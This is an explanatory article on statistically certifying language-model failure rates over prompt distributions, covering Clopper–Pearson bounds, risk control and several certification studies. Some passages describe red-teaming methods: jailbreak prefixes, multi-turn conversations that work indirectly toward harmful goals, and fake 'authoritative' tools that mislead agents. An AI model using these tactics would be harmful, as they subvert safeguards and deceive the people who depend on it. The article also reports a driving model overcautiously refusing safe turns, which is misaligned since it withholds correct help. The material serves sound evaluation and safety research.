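# Certifying a language model's failure rate over a distribution of prompts

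## What a bound on a failure rate says

A statistical certificate for a language model gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a prompt drawn at random from a described collection. It also states a confidence level, usually 95%, which is how often the method produces bounds that contain the true probability. A hospital that wanted a model to answer questions about medicines could describe the questions it expects from patients, draw 200 of them at random and have a pharmacist mark the model's answers. If 10 were wrong, the hospital could conclude with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate on such questions is between about 2.4% and 9.0%.

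The *prompt distribution* is the rule for drawing prompts, and it sets how likely each prompt is. The pharmacist in the example is the *judge*, a role that researchers more often give to a program or another language model. A *specification* consists of a prompt distribution and the test that an answer must pass. Every certificate holds for one model and one specification.

### One prompt, many answers

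A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that repeated calls with the same prompt generally return different answers.

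Operators can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token. This "removes the deliberate randomness but not quite all of it", according to the language benchmark *M-GATE* (2026). Small differences in how graphics chips round their sums can still change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and everything after that token may change as a result.

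The variation is large enough to turn good answers into bad ones. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled each reply a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Some of this came from changing the temperature, but at temperature 1.0 the label still varied across the five seeds for 13–24% of requests. At temperature 0 it varied for 5–12%, partly because the judging model labeled replies inconsistently.

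Much stronger models behave the same way on longer tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Some of this variation may have come from the simulated customer in each run. So on a great many prompts, a model fails with some probability rather than always or never.

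### The failure rate

Let D be a prompt distribution. Draw a prompt x from D, let the model draw an answer y to x, and show both to the judge. The failure rate is

p = Pr(the judge rejects y), with x drawn from D and y drawn from the model's answers to x.

Chance enters twice, through the prompt and through the answer. To see how p averages over both, write q(x) for the probability that the judge rejects an answer to one fixed prompt x. Then p is the sum of D(x) · q(x) over all prompts. Take a medicines assistant that only ever receives three questions:

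| Prompt | Probability under D | Failure probability q(x) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the usual dose of ibuprofen? | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Can I take ibuprofen with aspirin? | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Can I take ibuprofen with lithium? | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| **Failure rate p** | | | **0.16** |

The assistant fails on 16% of randomly drawn questions, and the lithium question accounts for three quarters of those failures. If patients asked the three questions with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 instead, its failure rate would be 6.1%. Since p depends on both the model and the prompt distribution, it makes no sense to quote it for the model alone.

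A trial that draws a fresh prompt and a fresh answer fails with probability exactly 0.16, however different the three questions are. The number of failures in n independent trials is therefore binomial, like the number of heads in n flips of a biased coin. Redrawing the prompt for each trial is enough to make the failure probability constant. *QuaCer-C* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), an early paper on certificates for question answering, instead justifies the constant probability by the expectation that similar prompts elicit similar responses, which is a stronger assumption than necessary.

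Asking the lithium question 200 times would instead measure q for that one question. Nazeri and colleagues study this single-prompt quantity and criticize earlier estimates of harmful output for considering chance in the prompt but neglecting chance in the model. Different mixes of the two can also give the same p. A model that always fails on 16% of prompts and never on the rest has the same failure rate as one that fails 16% of the time on every prompt, but a user who can ask again is much better off with the second.

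The definition counts the responses that the judge rejects, and judges make mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which also treats both prompt and response as random, therefore distinguishes the true failure rate from the noisy rate measured by an imperfect judge. A certificate computed from a judge's labels bounds the noisy rate unless the computation corrects for the judge's errors.

### What the 95% refers to

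We know the toy assistant's true failure rate is 16%, so we can check a tester's bounds against it. Suppose a tester who has not seen the table draws 200 questions, counts 34 failures and applies the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to turn such a count into bounds. The 95% confidence bounds are about 12% and 23%, which contain the true rate. A colleague repeats the exercise and counts 20 failures, which gives bounds of about 6% and 15%. These exclude the true rate, but neither tester can tell whose bounds are wrong. 95% confidence means that over many repetitions of the exercise, at most one in twenty will produce bounds that exclude the true rate.

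The 95% guarantee therefore applies to the procedure. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which is random, from the interval it yields on one occasion, which is fixed. The usual mistake is to read the colleague's result as "there is a 95% chance that the failure rate lies between 6% and 15%". *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to such errors, calls this reading a common fallacy, because an interval already computed either contains the true value or does not. To put a probability on the failure rate itself, a tester must add an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test (a prior distribution) and compute a different kind of interval, called a Bayesian credible interval.

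Training does little to prevent people from misreading confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% interval. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no meaningful difference. The certification literature can also encourage the mistake. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) states that the interval "contains the true probability p with probability 1−δ", where 1−δ is the confidence level. This is correct for an interval that has not yet been computed, but most readers will apply it to the computed interval they see in the paper.

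The difference matters in practice when certificates come in batches. *QuaCer-C* contains 50 certificates for each model, at 95% confidence. Even if every assumption behind them holds, two or three of the 50 may well miss the true rate, with no indication of which ones.

### "Never fails" and "seldom fails"

Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software, traditionally aims to show that a system fails on no input in a given region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the task for neural networks as either proving that a property holds for every input in the region or finding a counterexample. The result is a yes-or-no certificate. A quantitative certificate makes the weaker claim that the system fails with probability at most x on inputs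 from a stated distribution.

Asking whether a language model ever fails is hardly worthwhile, because the answer is already known to be yes. People find prompts that make well-known models misbehave without much trouble, and *QuaCer-C* dismisses binary certificates as "trivial and pointless" for this reason. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, likewise argue that among such diverse prompts there will always be some that draw a biased answer. Random sampling makes it even harder to claim that a model never fails, since a harmful answer usually has a tiny but nonzero probability even on an innocuous prompt. One bad answer is enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't show whether such answers come once in ten prompts or once in a million.

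Yes-or-no verifiers also face a technical obstacle, which is that their bounds can be too loose to give an answer. These verifiers work from a network's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and follow a whole region of inputs through the layers at once. The method that takes the least computation keeps a range for each neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of what goes wrong. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that has kept only the two ranges has no record that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs, so it computes a range of −4 to 4. That range is certain to contain the true values, but it is twice as wide as it should be, and the excess compounds from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and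 Ilyushin replaced a sharper method's intermediate results with such ranges, the final bounds of a four-layer network shifted by about 4 to 6 units, and those of a six-layer network by more than 700. With bounds that loose, the verifier returns "unknown".

Sharper methods keep track of the shared ingredients but use more memory. In one test, a network with a single very wide hidden layer, whose weights fill about 4 gigabytes, needed almost 27 gigabytes of memory to verify. Methods that guarantee a definite answer split the problem into cases, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add multiplications between quantities that all depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that verifying transformers "still remains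 at a very early stage". Their experiments cover ten small models that classify the sentiment of a text, and much of their work aims to reduce false alarms, in which the loose bounds violate the property but the network does not.

All of these are white-box methods, which need the model's internals. Many of the leading models are available only through an API, an interface over which customers send prompts and receive answers while the company keeps the weights. An outside tester cannot run a white-box verifier on such a model at any price. Sampling is a black-box method: it needs the answers and nothing else, and its cost in trials does not depend on how many layers produced them. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, made the comparison on five image classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units. ERAN, then the most scalable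 yes-or-no verifier they knew of, timed out on all five. Their own sampling tool finished within 2,000 seconds per image, and gave a definite answer in more than 98% of cases. It was answering an easier question, of course. (Some later methods sit in between and derive proofs from the token probabilities that a model reveals.)

### Averages and worst cases

White-box verifiers mostly prove *local robustness*. They take one input, such as a film review that the network classifies as positive, and prove that no small change within a stated distance alters the classification. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it holds even against an opponent who chooses the change, but it applies only to inputs near that one review. A certificate over a prompt distribution covers a far larger and more varied set of inputs, but it bounds only their average failure rate.

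Failure rate and distance to the nearest failing input can rank systems in opposite orders. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers tested around the same input. The first has no failing inputs until fairly far away, but beyond that distance most inputs fail. The second has failing inputs close by, but they occupy a thin region and it is right nearly everywhere else. The second classifier is therefore easier to attack but fails less often on random inputs. In practice the measures often agree, at least for images. Across 38 networks, the largest disturbance at which failing inputs stayed rare had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest disturbance at which a standard attack succeeded.

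That agreement may not hold for language models, because an attacker can write any prompt, including one far from any ordinary prompt. Even if the failure rate is at most 1%, the model could fail every time on a prompt that has a probability of 1% or less under the distribution. Testers can include hostile prompts in the distribution, as Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues do, but the result is still an average over the hostile prompts that the testers thought of.

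### Origins

The statistics date from 1934, when Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published their interval for a binomial probability. Lytsy and colleagues trace confidence intervals in general to Jerzy Neyman in the same year. By the 1980s, software engineers were running programs on inputs drawn at random from a model of expected use and estimating reliability from the failures they saw. Baluta and colleagues applied this approach to large neural networks in 2020. Their tool decides whether a property holds for less than a chosen fraction of inputs, with an error probability that the user sets, and it assumes only that the user can draw independent samples. The first certificates for language models followed in 2024. *QuaCer-C*, in February, covered questions answered from supplied text, and Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues covered bias. Others then extended the method to harmful replies in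 long conversations and to AI agents' choice of tools. By the end of 2025 there was a programming language, Lumos, for writing the specifications to be certified.

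## The case for certificates computed from random prompts

Most of the arguments for certifying language models by random sampling come from Gagandeep Singh's research group at the University of Illinois, which wrote several of its papers with researchers at Amazon. The group presents certification as an alternative to benchmarks, the fixed lists of test questions that developers use to score models. Chaudhary and colleagues object in their paper on bias that such lists are too short, that models may have seen the questions in training, and that the scores guarantee nothing about other prompts.

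### What a fixed list of questions misses

Conversations show most clearly how little a list can cover. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, imagine a benchmark of 20 scripted attacks, each consisting of five questions. It can expose at most 20 dangerous conversations. But an attacker could combine the 100 questions freely, which gives 100^5, or 10 billion, possible conversations of the same length. If a certificate puts the probability of a dangerous reply between 0.4 and 0.6, they argue, then at least 40% of those conversations can produce one. (This step from a probability to a share of conversations works only if the distribution makes every conversation equally likely.)

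A certificate can bound the failure rate over a whole distribution because a known rule picks its test prompts at random, not because it tests more of them. The bias certificates use 50 trials each, far fewer than most benchmarks contain. A polling company can learn about as much from 1,000 people in a country of 300 million as from 1,000 people in a city of 300,000, if it chooses them at random. Likewise, 50 random conversations bound the failure rate equally well whether the distribution contains ten thousand conversations or ten billion. Nobody drew the 20 scripted attacks at random from the 10 billion, so no formula connects the score on them to the failure rate on the rest.

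A fixed list of prompts can hide bias, as the bias paper shows. Chaudhary and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 250 pairs of prompts about people in various professions, identical except for gender. They put the same jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its safety training, before each prompt. GPT-4's answers were unbiased 99.9% of the time. They then varied the jailbreak at random, mixing in instructions from a second one and occasionally replacing a token. The lower and upper bounds on the rate of unbiased answers now averaged 0.80 and 0.96. This is strong evidence for varying the prompts but weaker evidence for computing intervals, because a plain average over the same varied prompts would have fallen too.

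A high benchmark score may also partly reflect memorization, because developers train models on nearly all the public text they can find, including published benchmarks. Random generation makes the exact prompt new. For example, one of the bias specifications puts 100 random tokens in front of each question, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. The source material is still public, though. The questions come from two well-known bias datasets, and *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), the later version of the QuaCer-C paper, likewise builds its prompts from Wikipedia and a public medical database.

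Even so, leakage does less damage to a certificate than to a benchmark. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of prompts from the same generator that the tester will use. The tester's fresh draws still measure the model's true failure rate on that distribution, so the certificate is still valid. The training may have made that rate a poor guide to how often the model fails on other prompts, which the certificate doesn't cover.

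The group complains most about the missing guarantee. A score of 94% on a list of questions bounds the failure rate on a larger population of questions only if the list is a random sample from that population. Wang and colleagues call findings without statistical guarantees "unreliable and non-generalizable". Chaudhary and colleagues point to studies with conflicting findings on whether larger models are more robust to noise in the prompt, and they blame the conflict on leakage and small test sets. That may be right, but the findings could also conflict because the studies tested different tasks and kinds of noise.

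In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues go further and say that black-box sampling provides "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". This claim is too strong even for their own work, since one of their specifications combines sampling with an exact verifier.

### The procedure

Suppose that a hospital wants a certificate for its assistant's answers about combining medicines. It would proceed as follows.

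1. The tester writes the specification. The prompt distribution might pick one of five phrasings of "Can I take A with B?" and then two different medicines from a list of 400, all with equal probability. This gives 798,000 possible prompts. To pass, an answer must agree with the hospital's database of drug interactions.
2. A program draws n prompts independently from the distribution, say 50. The tester fixes n beforehand, because stopping when the results look good would invalidate the stated confidence.
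3. The program sends each prompt to the model in a fresh session, with the settings that patients will use.
4. The judge labels each answer a pass or a failure.
5. The program counts the passes. Call this count k.
6. The program computes a lower and an upper bound from k, n and the confidence level.

A trial can be larger than a single prompt. In the bias certificates, it is a pair of prompts, and the judge compares the two answers. For Wang and colleagues, it is a whole conversation, which fails if any reply reveals the dangerous information. The arithmetic is the same as long as every trial gets one label.

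The procedure is quick and easy to automate. Chaudhary and colleagues needed one or two minutes per certificate for models that respond reasonably fast. In the Lumos language, one line sets the confidence level, the number of samples n and the interval method, and the program then runs everything below that line n times from the same starting state.

### Deriving the Clopper–Pearson interval

Everything up to the count is ordinary testing. The statistical guarantee comes from the last step, where the Illinois group uses the Clopper–Pearson interval.

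The success rate s is one minus the failure rate. The number of passes in n independent trials is binomial, so the probability of exactly j passes is C(n, j) · s^j · (1 − s)^(n−j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n.

Now suppose that the hospital's assistant passes 47 times out of 50. If its true success rate s were 0.80, the probability of 47 or more passes would be only 0.6%, so the result would have been a fluke. This probability rises with s and reaches 2.5% at s = 0.835, which is the lower bound. As s rises further, the probability of 47 or fewer passes falls, and it reaches 2.5% at s = 0.987, which is the upper bound. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.835 to 0.987.

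In general, the lower bound L and the upper bound U solve these two equations:

Σ (j = k to n) C(n, j) · L^j · (1 − L)^(n−j) = 0.025

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · U^j · (1 − U)^(n−j) = 0.025

The first sum is the probability of k or more passes at success rate L, and the second is the probability of k or fewer at success rate U. For a different confidence level, 1 − α, both right-hand sides become α/2. If k = 0, the lower bound is 0, and if k = n, the upper bound is 1. Otherwise, each sum changes in only one direction as the rate increases, so each equation has a single solution, which a computer can find quickly.

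The toy assistant with three questions, whose true success rate is 0.84, illustrates why the confidence is never below 95%. If we repeatedly test it on 50 prompts, the lower bound will be above 0.84 whenever the number of passes is so high that an assistant with a success rate of 0.84 would reach or exceed it less than 2.5% of the time. This happens with 48, 49 or 50 passes, which together have a probability of 0.9%. The upper bound will be below 0.84 with 36 passes or fewer, which have a probability of 2.2%. In all other cases the interval contains 0.84, so its real confidence is 96.9%.

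The argument works for any true rate. The counts that put the lower bound above the true rate are always the highest ones, and the equation for L limits their total probability to 2.5%. The equation for U does the same for the lowest counts, which put the upper bound below the true rate, so the total probability of error is at most 5%. It is usually less because counts are whole numbers. In the example, including 47 among the highest counts would have raised their total probability from 0.9% to 3.1%, above the 2.5% limit.

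Statisticians call such a method conservative, and Chaudhary and colleagues chose it for this reason. The alternative in most textbooks is the observed average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which can fail badly for good models. A model with a true success rate of 0.98 will get through 50 prompts without a failure 36% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100% and misses the true rate. In this case, the textbook interval therefore contains the true rate less than 64% of the time, instead of the nominal 95%.

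Chaudhary and colleagues also checked the Clopper–Pearson method by simulation. For each of 11 success rates spaced evenly from 0 to 1, they generated 1,000 sets of 50 random passes and failures. The intervals contained the true rate more than 95% of the time at all 11 rates. The simulation involved no language model, so it confirms the mathematics but not that real prompts are independent or that a real judge is accurate.

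### A ceiling that depends on n

If all n trials pass, the equation for the lower bound becomes L^n = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/n). This gives 0.929 for n = 50 and 0.985 for n = 250, which are the highest lower bounds any model can get from that many prompts.

Some published results reach the ceiling. In the main table of the bias paper, 14 of the 46 average intervals are (0.93, 1.0), the best possible result after rounding. Llama-2 13B, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each have at least one such interval. Nearly every certificate in these averages must have come from 50 passes out of 50. The models may still differ a good deal, since a model that fails on 1% of prompts will pass all 50 about 61% of the time.

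Chaudhary and colleagues justify using 50 samples with an experiment on Mistral 7B, in which further samples changed the average bounds little. This argument is reasonable for models with middling success rates, where quadrupling the number of prompts only halves the width of the interval, but less convincing for the best models. If a model answers every prompt correctly, going from 50 to 250 prompts reduces the highest failure rate compatible with the certificate from 7.1% to 1.5%, which could easily determine whether a hospital uses the model.

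The same limit affects attempts to prove that a model is sometimes harmful. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers to a single prompt at two temperatures and computed 99% intervals for the probability of harm. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, so the lower bound stayed at zero. At temperature 1.0 they saw four, and the bounds jumped. With so few failures, one harmful answer more or fewer noticeably changes the certificate.

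### Other guarantees from the same answers

The table compares the two-sided interval with three other ways to turn a count of passes into a guarantee, for 47 and 50 passes out of 50.

| Type of guarantee | 47 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 95% interval | 0.835 to 0.987 | 0.929 to 1 |
| One-sided 95% lower bound | at least 0.852 | at least 0.942 |
| Test of whether the success rate exceeds 0.90, with 5% error | does not pass | passes |
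| 95% Bayesian credible interval, all rates equally plausible beforehand | 0.838 to 0.978 | 0.930 to 0.9995 |

A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% error allowance on one side, so it is a little tighter. It suits a hospital that only wants to know how bad its assistant could be, as long as the hospital chooses it before seeing the results. An upper bound on the rate of good responses can show that a model is bad. In the *Lumos* paper, Chaudhary and colleagues use one to show that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gives safe driving advice at most 10% of the time during certain right turns in the rain.

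The pass-or-fail test gives the least information. To pass at a limit of 0.90, a model must succeed on at least 49 of 50 prompts. A model with a true success rate of 0.95 would do this only 28% of the time, so most tests would reject a model that is good enough. A failed test may only mean that the sample was too small. Stricter limits need larger samples. At 0.99, the example in the *Lumos* paper, even a perfect model needs 299 prompts to pass. But the test gives an unambiguous answer, which a regulator may want.

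Only the Bayesian calculation gives the probability that this particular assistant meets the limit. If all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, 47 passes out of 50 make it 76% likely that the true rate exceeds 0.90. When the sample is small, this probability depends heavily on the starting assumption, which the Clopper–Pearson interval does not need. A skeptic who begins as if ten earlier prompts had produced five failures would get a probability of 15% from the same data.

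All four calculations assume that every answer either passes or fails. For scores anywhere between 0 and 1, such as toxicity ratings, testers can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Lumos also supports. It gives an interval of the average score plus or minus √(ln(2/α) / 2n). The interval is valid for any distribution of scores, but it is wide. With 50 prompts the margin is 0.19, so an average of 0.94 would give a lower bound of only 0.75.

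### Choosing a system that stays under a limit

A certificate measures a system without changing it, whereas risk-control methods use similar statistics to pick a setting that keeps the system's errors under a limit.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, apply the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before every user's question. In their example, a company pairs 5 possible instructions with 5 sample exchanges to make 25 combinations. It wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies will have a toxicity score below 0.05. The method runs every combination on the same random sample of user questions and computes an upper bound on the toxicity for each. It returns any combinations whose bound is under the limit, and the company can choose the most helpful of them. With probability at least 95%, every combination on the list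 meets the limit.

The method can also limit quantities other than an average, such as the mean loss among the worst-off 15% of users or the gap between demographic groups. This is an advantage over certifying a single failure rate, which could be low overall but high for one group. However, with one candidate prompt and a loss of 1 for each failure, the method is almost the same as certification, because it computes a one-sided bound on the failure rate and compares that bound with the limit.

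Conformal risk control usually adjusts a numerical threshold instead. A company might let its model answer only when some confidence score is above the threshold, and have it decline otherwise. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses the method to limit a measure such as the rate of safety violations, and treats the language models as black boxes. The standard rule looks at n calibration prompts, for which the correct labels are known, and accepts a threshold if

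(total loss on the n prompts + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit,

where B is the largest possible loss on one prompt. In effect, the rule assumes that the next prompt will go as badly as it can.

With 50 calibration prompts, no errors and B = 1, the left-hand side is 1/51, so the threshold qualifies for a limit of 2%. A Clopper–Pearson interval for a fixed threshold and the same 50 answers allows a failure rate of up to 7.1%. The 2% limit is lower because it applies to the average over all the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. The guarantee would still hold if half of those sets led to a threshold with no errors and the other half to one with a 4% failure rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this control "in expectation" from a stronger kind. The stronger kind, which is the one comparable to a certificate, keeps the risk under the limit for all but a small,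 chosen fraction of calibration sets.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a model's average error is above the limit, risk control can meet the limit only by making the model decline some prompts. Let μ be the model's average error when it answers everything, α the limit on its average error on the prompts it answers, and e the share it answers under risk control. The answered prompts contribute at most α · e to μ, and the others at most 1 − e. So μ ≤ α · e + (1 − e), and the model must decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all prompts. On a task of finding names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 0.24. To meet a limit of 0.10, it would have to decline at least 15.6% of prompts, and a smaller model with an error of 0.42 would have to decline at least 35.6%. In practice, the share declined is often higher than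 this minimum. With limits of 5–20%, the best of three methods found an acceptable threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit.

This result also makes certificates useful for risk control. If a certificate shows that a model fails on at least 20% of prompts, and a company can tolerate failures on 10% of the prompts the model answers, the company knows before any calibration that the model will have to decline at least 11% of prompts.

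The usual conformal guarantee averages over a randomly drawn prompt and guarantees nothing definite about any particular one, so Chaudhary and colleagues aren't quite right that conformal guarantees concern individual prompts while theirs concern whole distributions. They also distinguish the two methods, more convincingly, by where the prompts come from. Prompt Risk Control takes its questions from existing datasets, while Chaudhary and colleagues build generators that can supply as many new prompts as the tester wants. But both methods need random samples from the distribution that the guarantee covers, and Zollo and colleagues require that distribution to be the one the model will face in deployment.

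### Use in industry

Chaudhary and colleagues write in *Lumos* that statistical certification "has already been adopted for evaluation by major industry players", citing only the 2025 technical report on Amazon's Nova 2 models.

That report supports a much smaller claim. In a paragraph on safety benchmarks, Amazon lists several it built with partners, including a certification framework called QRLLM, for which it cites Wang and colleagues' paper on dangerous conversations under an earlier title. Amazon says its Nova models performed strongly in these evaluations, but it gives no bounds, confidence level or number of samples for any Nova 2 model. There are bounds for an older model, Nova Premier, which Wang and colleagues rank with Claude Sonnet 4 as the safest they tested.

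The evidence concerns only one company, Amazon, which is not an independent adopter. Three of the conversation paper's six authors work there, and a joint Amazon–Illinois research center helped fund Lumos. Amazon is clearly interested in the method, but its report does not connect any certificate to a decision about releasing a model.

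## How the prompts are drawn

A Clopper–Pearson interval requires independent trials that all have the same probability of failure. The simplest way to get them is to write the prompt distribution as a short program with random choices and run it again for each trial. The Lumos language is built for writing such programs.

### From a graph to a prompt

A Lumos program starts from a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, each with some text attached. In one example from Chaudhary and colleagues, the nodes are drugs and diseases. An edge means either that the drug treats the disease or that it is contraindicated, so that people with the disease should not take it. Here is a small graph of this kind with three drugs:

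| Drug | Treats | Contraindicated for |
|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol | hypertension, angina | asthma |
| Propranolol | hypertension, migraine | asthma |
| Lisinopril | hypertension, heart failure | angioedema |

The program picks a drug at random, then one of the diseases it treats, then one for which it is contraindicated. Suppose it picks metoprolol, hypertension and asthma. It puts the two diseases into a template to get "Which drug treats hypertension and is contraindicated for asthma?" The full prompt also lists four drugs to choose from, three of them wrong. The program has to look up every drug that fits the question before it picks the wrong ones, because propranolol, for example, would also be a correct answer.

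The programmer gives each candidate a weight, and Lumos divides each weight by the total to get probabilities. Even with equal weights at every step, the five questions are not equally likely. Two drugs lead to the question about hypertension and asthma, so it has a probability of 1/3, while the other four have 1/6 each. A model that failed only on the hypertension and asthma question would have a failure rate of 33%. If the program instead picked one of the five questions with equal probability, the failure rate would be 20%. Either distribution is legitimate, but a tester could easily choose one without meaning to.

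Short programs make such choices easier to spot. Chaudhary and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write Lumos programs from English descriptions. It produced correct programs for every specification in the paper, although some descriptions needed up to three revisions. The programs were about half as long as their Python equivalents.

The same approach works for conversations, agents' choice of tools and images of traffic. (It also generates the random prefixes in the bias certificates.)

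### Conversations as random paths

Wang and colleagues certified how often a model gives dangerous information during a conversation. They used 68 scenarios, each with one harmful goal, of which 28 involved chemical or biological harm and 40 involved cybercrime. For each scenario, three language models wrote a total of 100 questions that approach the goal indirectly, through a related person or book. If the goal is to build a bomb, for example, a question might be about Alfred Nobel's work. The questions form a graph, in which an edge joins two questions if a standard text-similarity model rates their meanings as close but not nearly identical.

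Wang and colleagues drew conversations from these questions in four ways:

- **Random questions:** the program ignores the edges and puts a jailbreak before each question with a probability of 20%.
- **Path:** each question is a random neighbor of the one before, with no repeats.
- **Path with a harmful ending:** the last question must also be close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive:** after a refusal the program moves to a question less similar to the goal, and after an answer to a more similar one.

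Each certificate used 50 conversations, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds on the probability of a dangerous reply in the cybercrime scenarios, for three of the six models.

| Model | Random questions | Path | Harmful ending | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72–0.94 | 0.47–0.75 | 0.54–0.81 | 0.54–0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.09–0.31 | 0.23–0.51 | 0.31–0.60 | 0.32–0.61 |
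| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.03–0.21 | 0.12–0.37 | 0.20–0.47 | 0.20–0.47 |

Random questions with jailbreaks were the most effective attack on DeepSeek-R1 and the least effective on the other two models. Testing with only that design would have made Claude Sonnet 4 look much safer than it did under the other designs.

In the adaptive design, each question depends on the model's last reply. The trials are still independent, because each trial is a whole conversation and every conversation starts from scratch under the same rule. The questions within a conversation can depend on each other in any way. The design does affect comparisons between models, because two models that refuse different questions will then be asked different questions.

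Treating the conversation as one trial also avoids having to multiply separate bounds for each turn. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that the product of such bounds shrinks exponentially with the number of turns. If a model is safe with a probability of at least 95% at every turn, the product guarantees only a 77% probability of safety over five turns and 36% over twenty.

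Wang and colleagues also asked the questions one at a time, and conclude that single-question tests substantially underestimate the risk. In 157 of 160 certificates for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound was more than 0.05 above the share of single questions that drew a dangerous reply. I would expect much of this gap even if context made no difference, because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail. If it fails on 20% of single questions, five independent questions will produce at least one failure 67% of the time. The comparison with fixed conversations of five questions is fairer, and there the lower bound was more than 0.05 higher in only 22 of the 160 cases.

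### Tools that change between rounds

Agents are language models that act through software tools, such as a calendar or a database. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) studies agents that choose tools from a public registry, where anyone can publish one. A search component first narrows 300 tools to the 10 that best match the user's request. The model then reads their names and descriptions and picks one.

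Each trial consists of one random request and ten rounds. In each round, another language model writes five new tools, taking into account the agent's choice in the previous round. The program makes these tools more convincing by copying the parameters of a real tool, swapping letters for look-alikes and adding labels such as "[official]". A trial succeeds only if the agent picks a suitable tool in all ten rounds. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per specification and computed a one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate.

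Without the new tools, four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters chose a suitable tool 71–77% of the time. The upper bound on this rate fell to about 20% when the new tools looked authoritative, and also when near-duplicates crowded the suitable tools out of the search results. Other tricks lowered the bound less; it was about 65% when the new tools requested administrator rights that the user did not have.

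The fall from over 70% to 20% exaggerates the effect of the new tools, because the first figure is for one choice and the second is for ten in a row. For Llama 3.1 8B facing authoritative-looking tools, the upper bound was 81% with no new tools, 50% after one round, 30% after five and 20% after ten. Only the drop from 81% to 50% compares one choice with one choice, and it is still large. The attacker's feedback also matters, since the ten-round bound was 37% when the tool-writing model could not see the agent's choices.

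### Driving scenes

For vision-language models, which take images as well as text, the graph describes a traffic scene. In the braking specification, the program places either a barrier or nothing in front of the car. A driving simulator turns this description into an image, and the model has to say whether the car needs to stop. The program knows whether it placed a barrier, so the judge only has to compare a yes or no with the right answer. Chaudhary and colleagues give these 95% bounds on the rate of correct answers, from 200 scenes each:

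| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |

The road is always clear in the right-turn scenes, so the correct answer is always yes. Qwen2-VL was correct at most 10% of the time in the rain, which the paper presents as a critical safety failure, but every failure was a failure to approve a turn that the car could have made. In the paper's example, the model is overcautious and wrongly advises against turning because of poor visibility. Both models did better on the braking question in the rain, which would make sense if rain simply makes them more cautious. Including some blocked turns in the distribution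 could have distinguished caution from poor vision.

### What breaks independence

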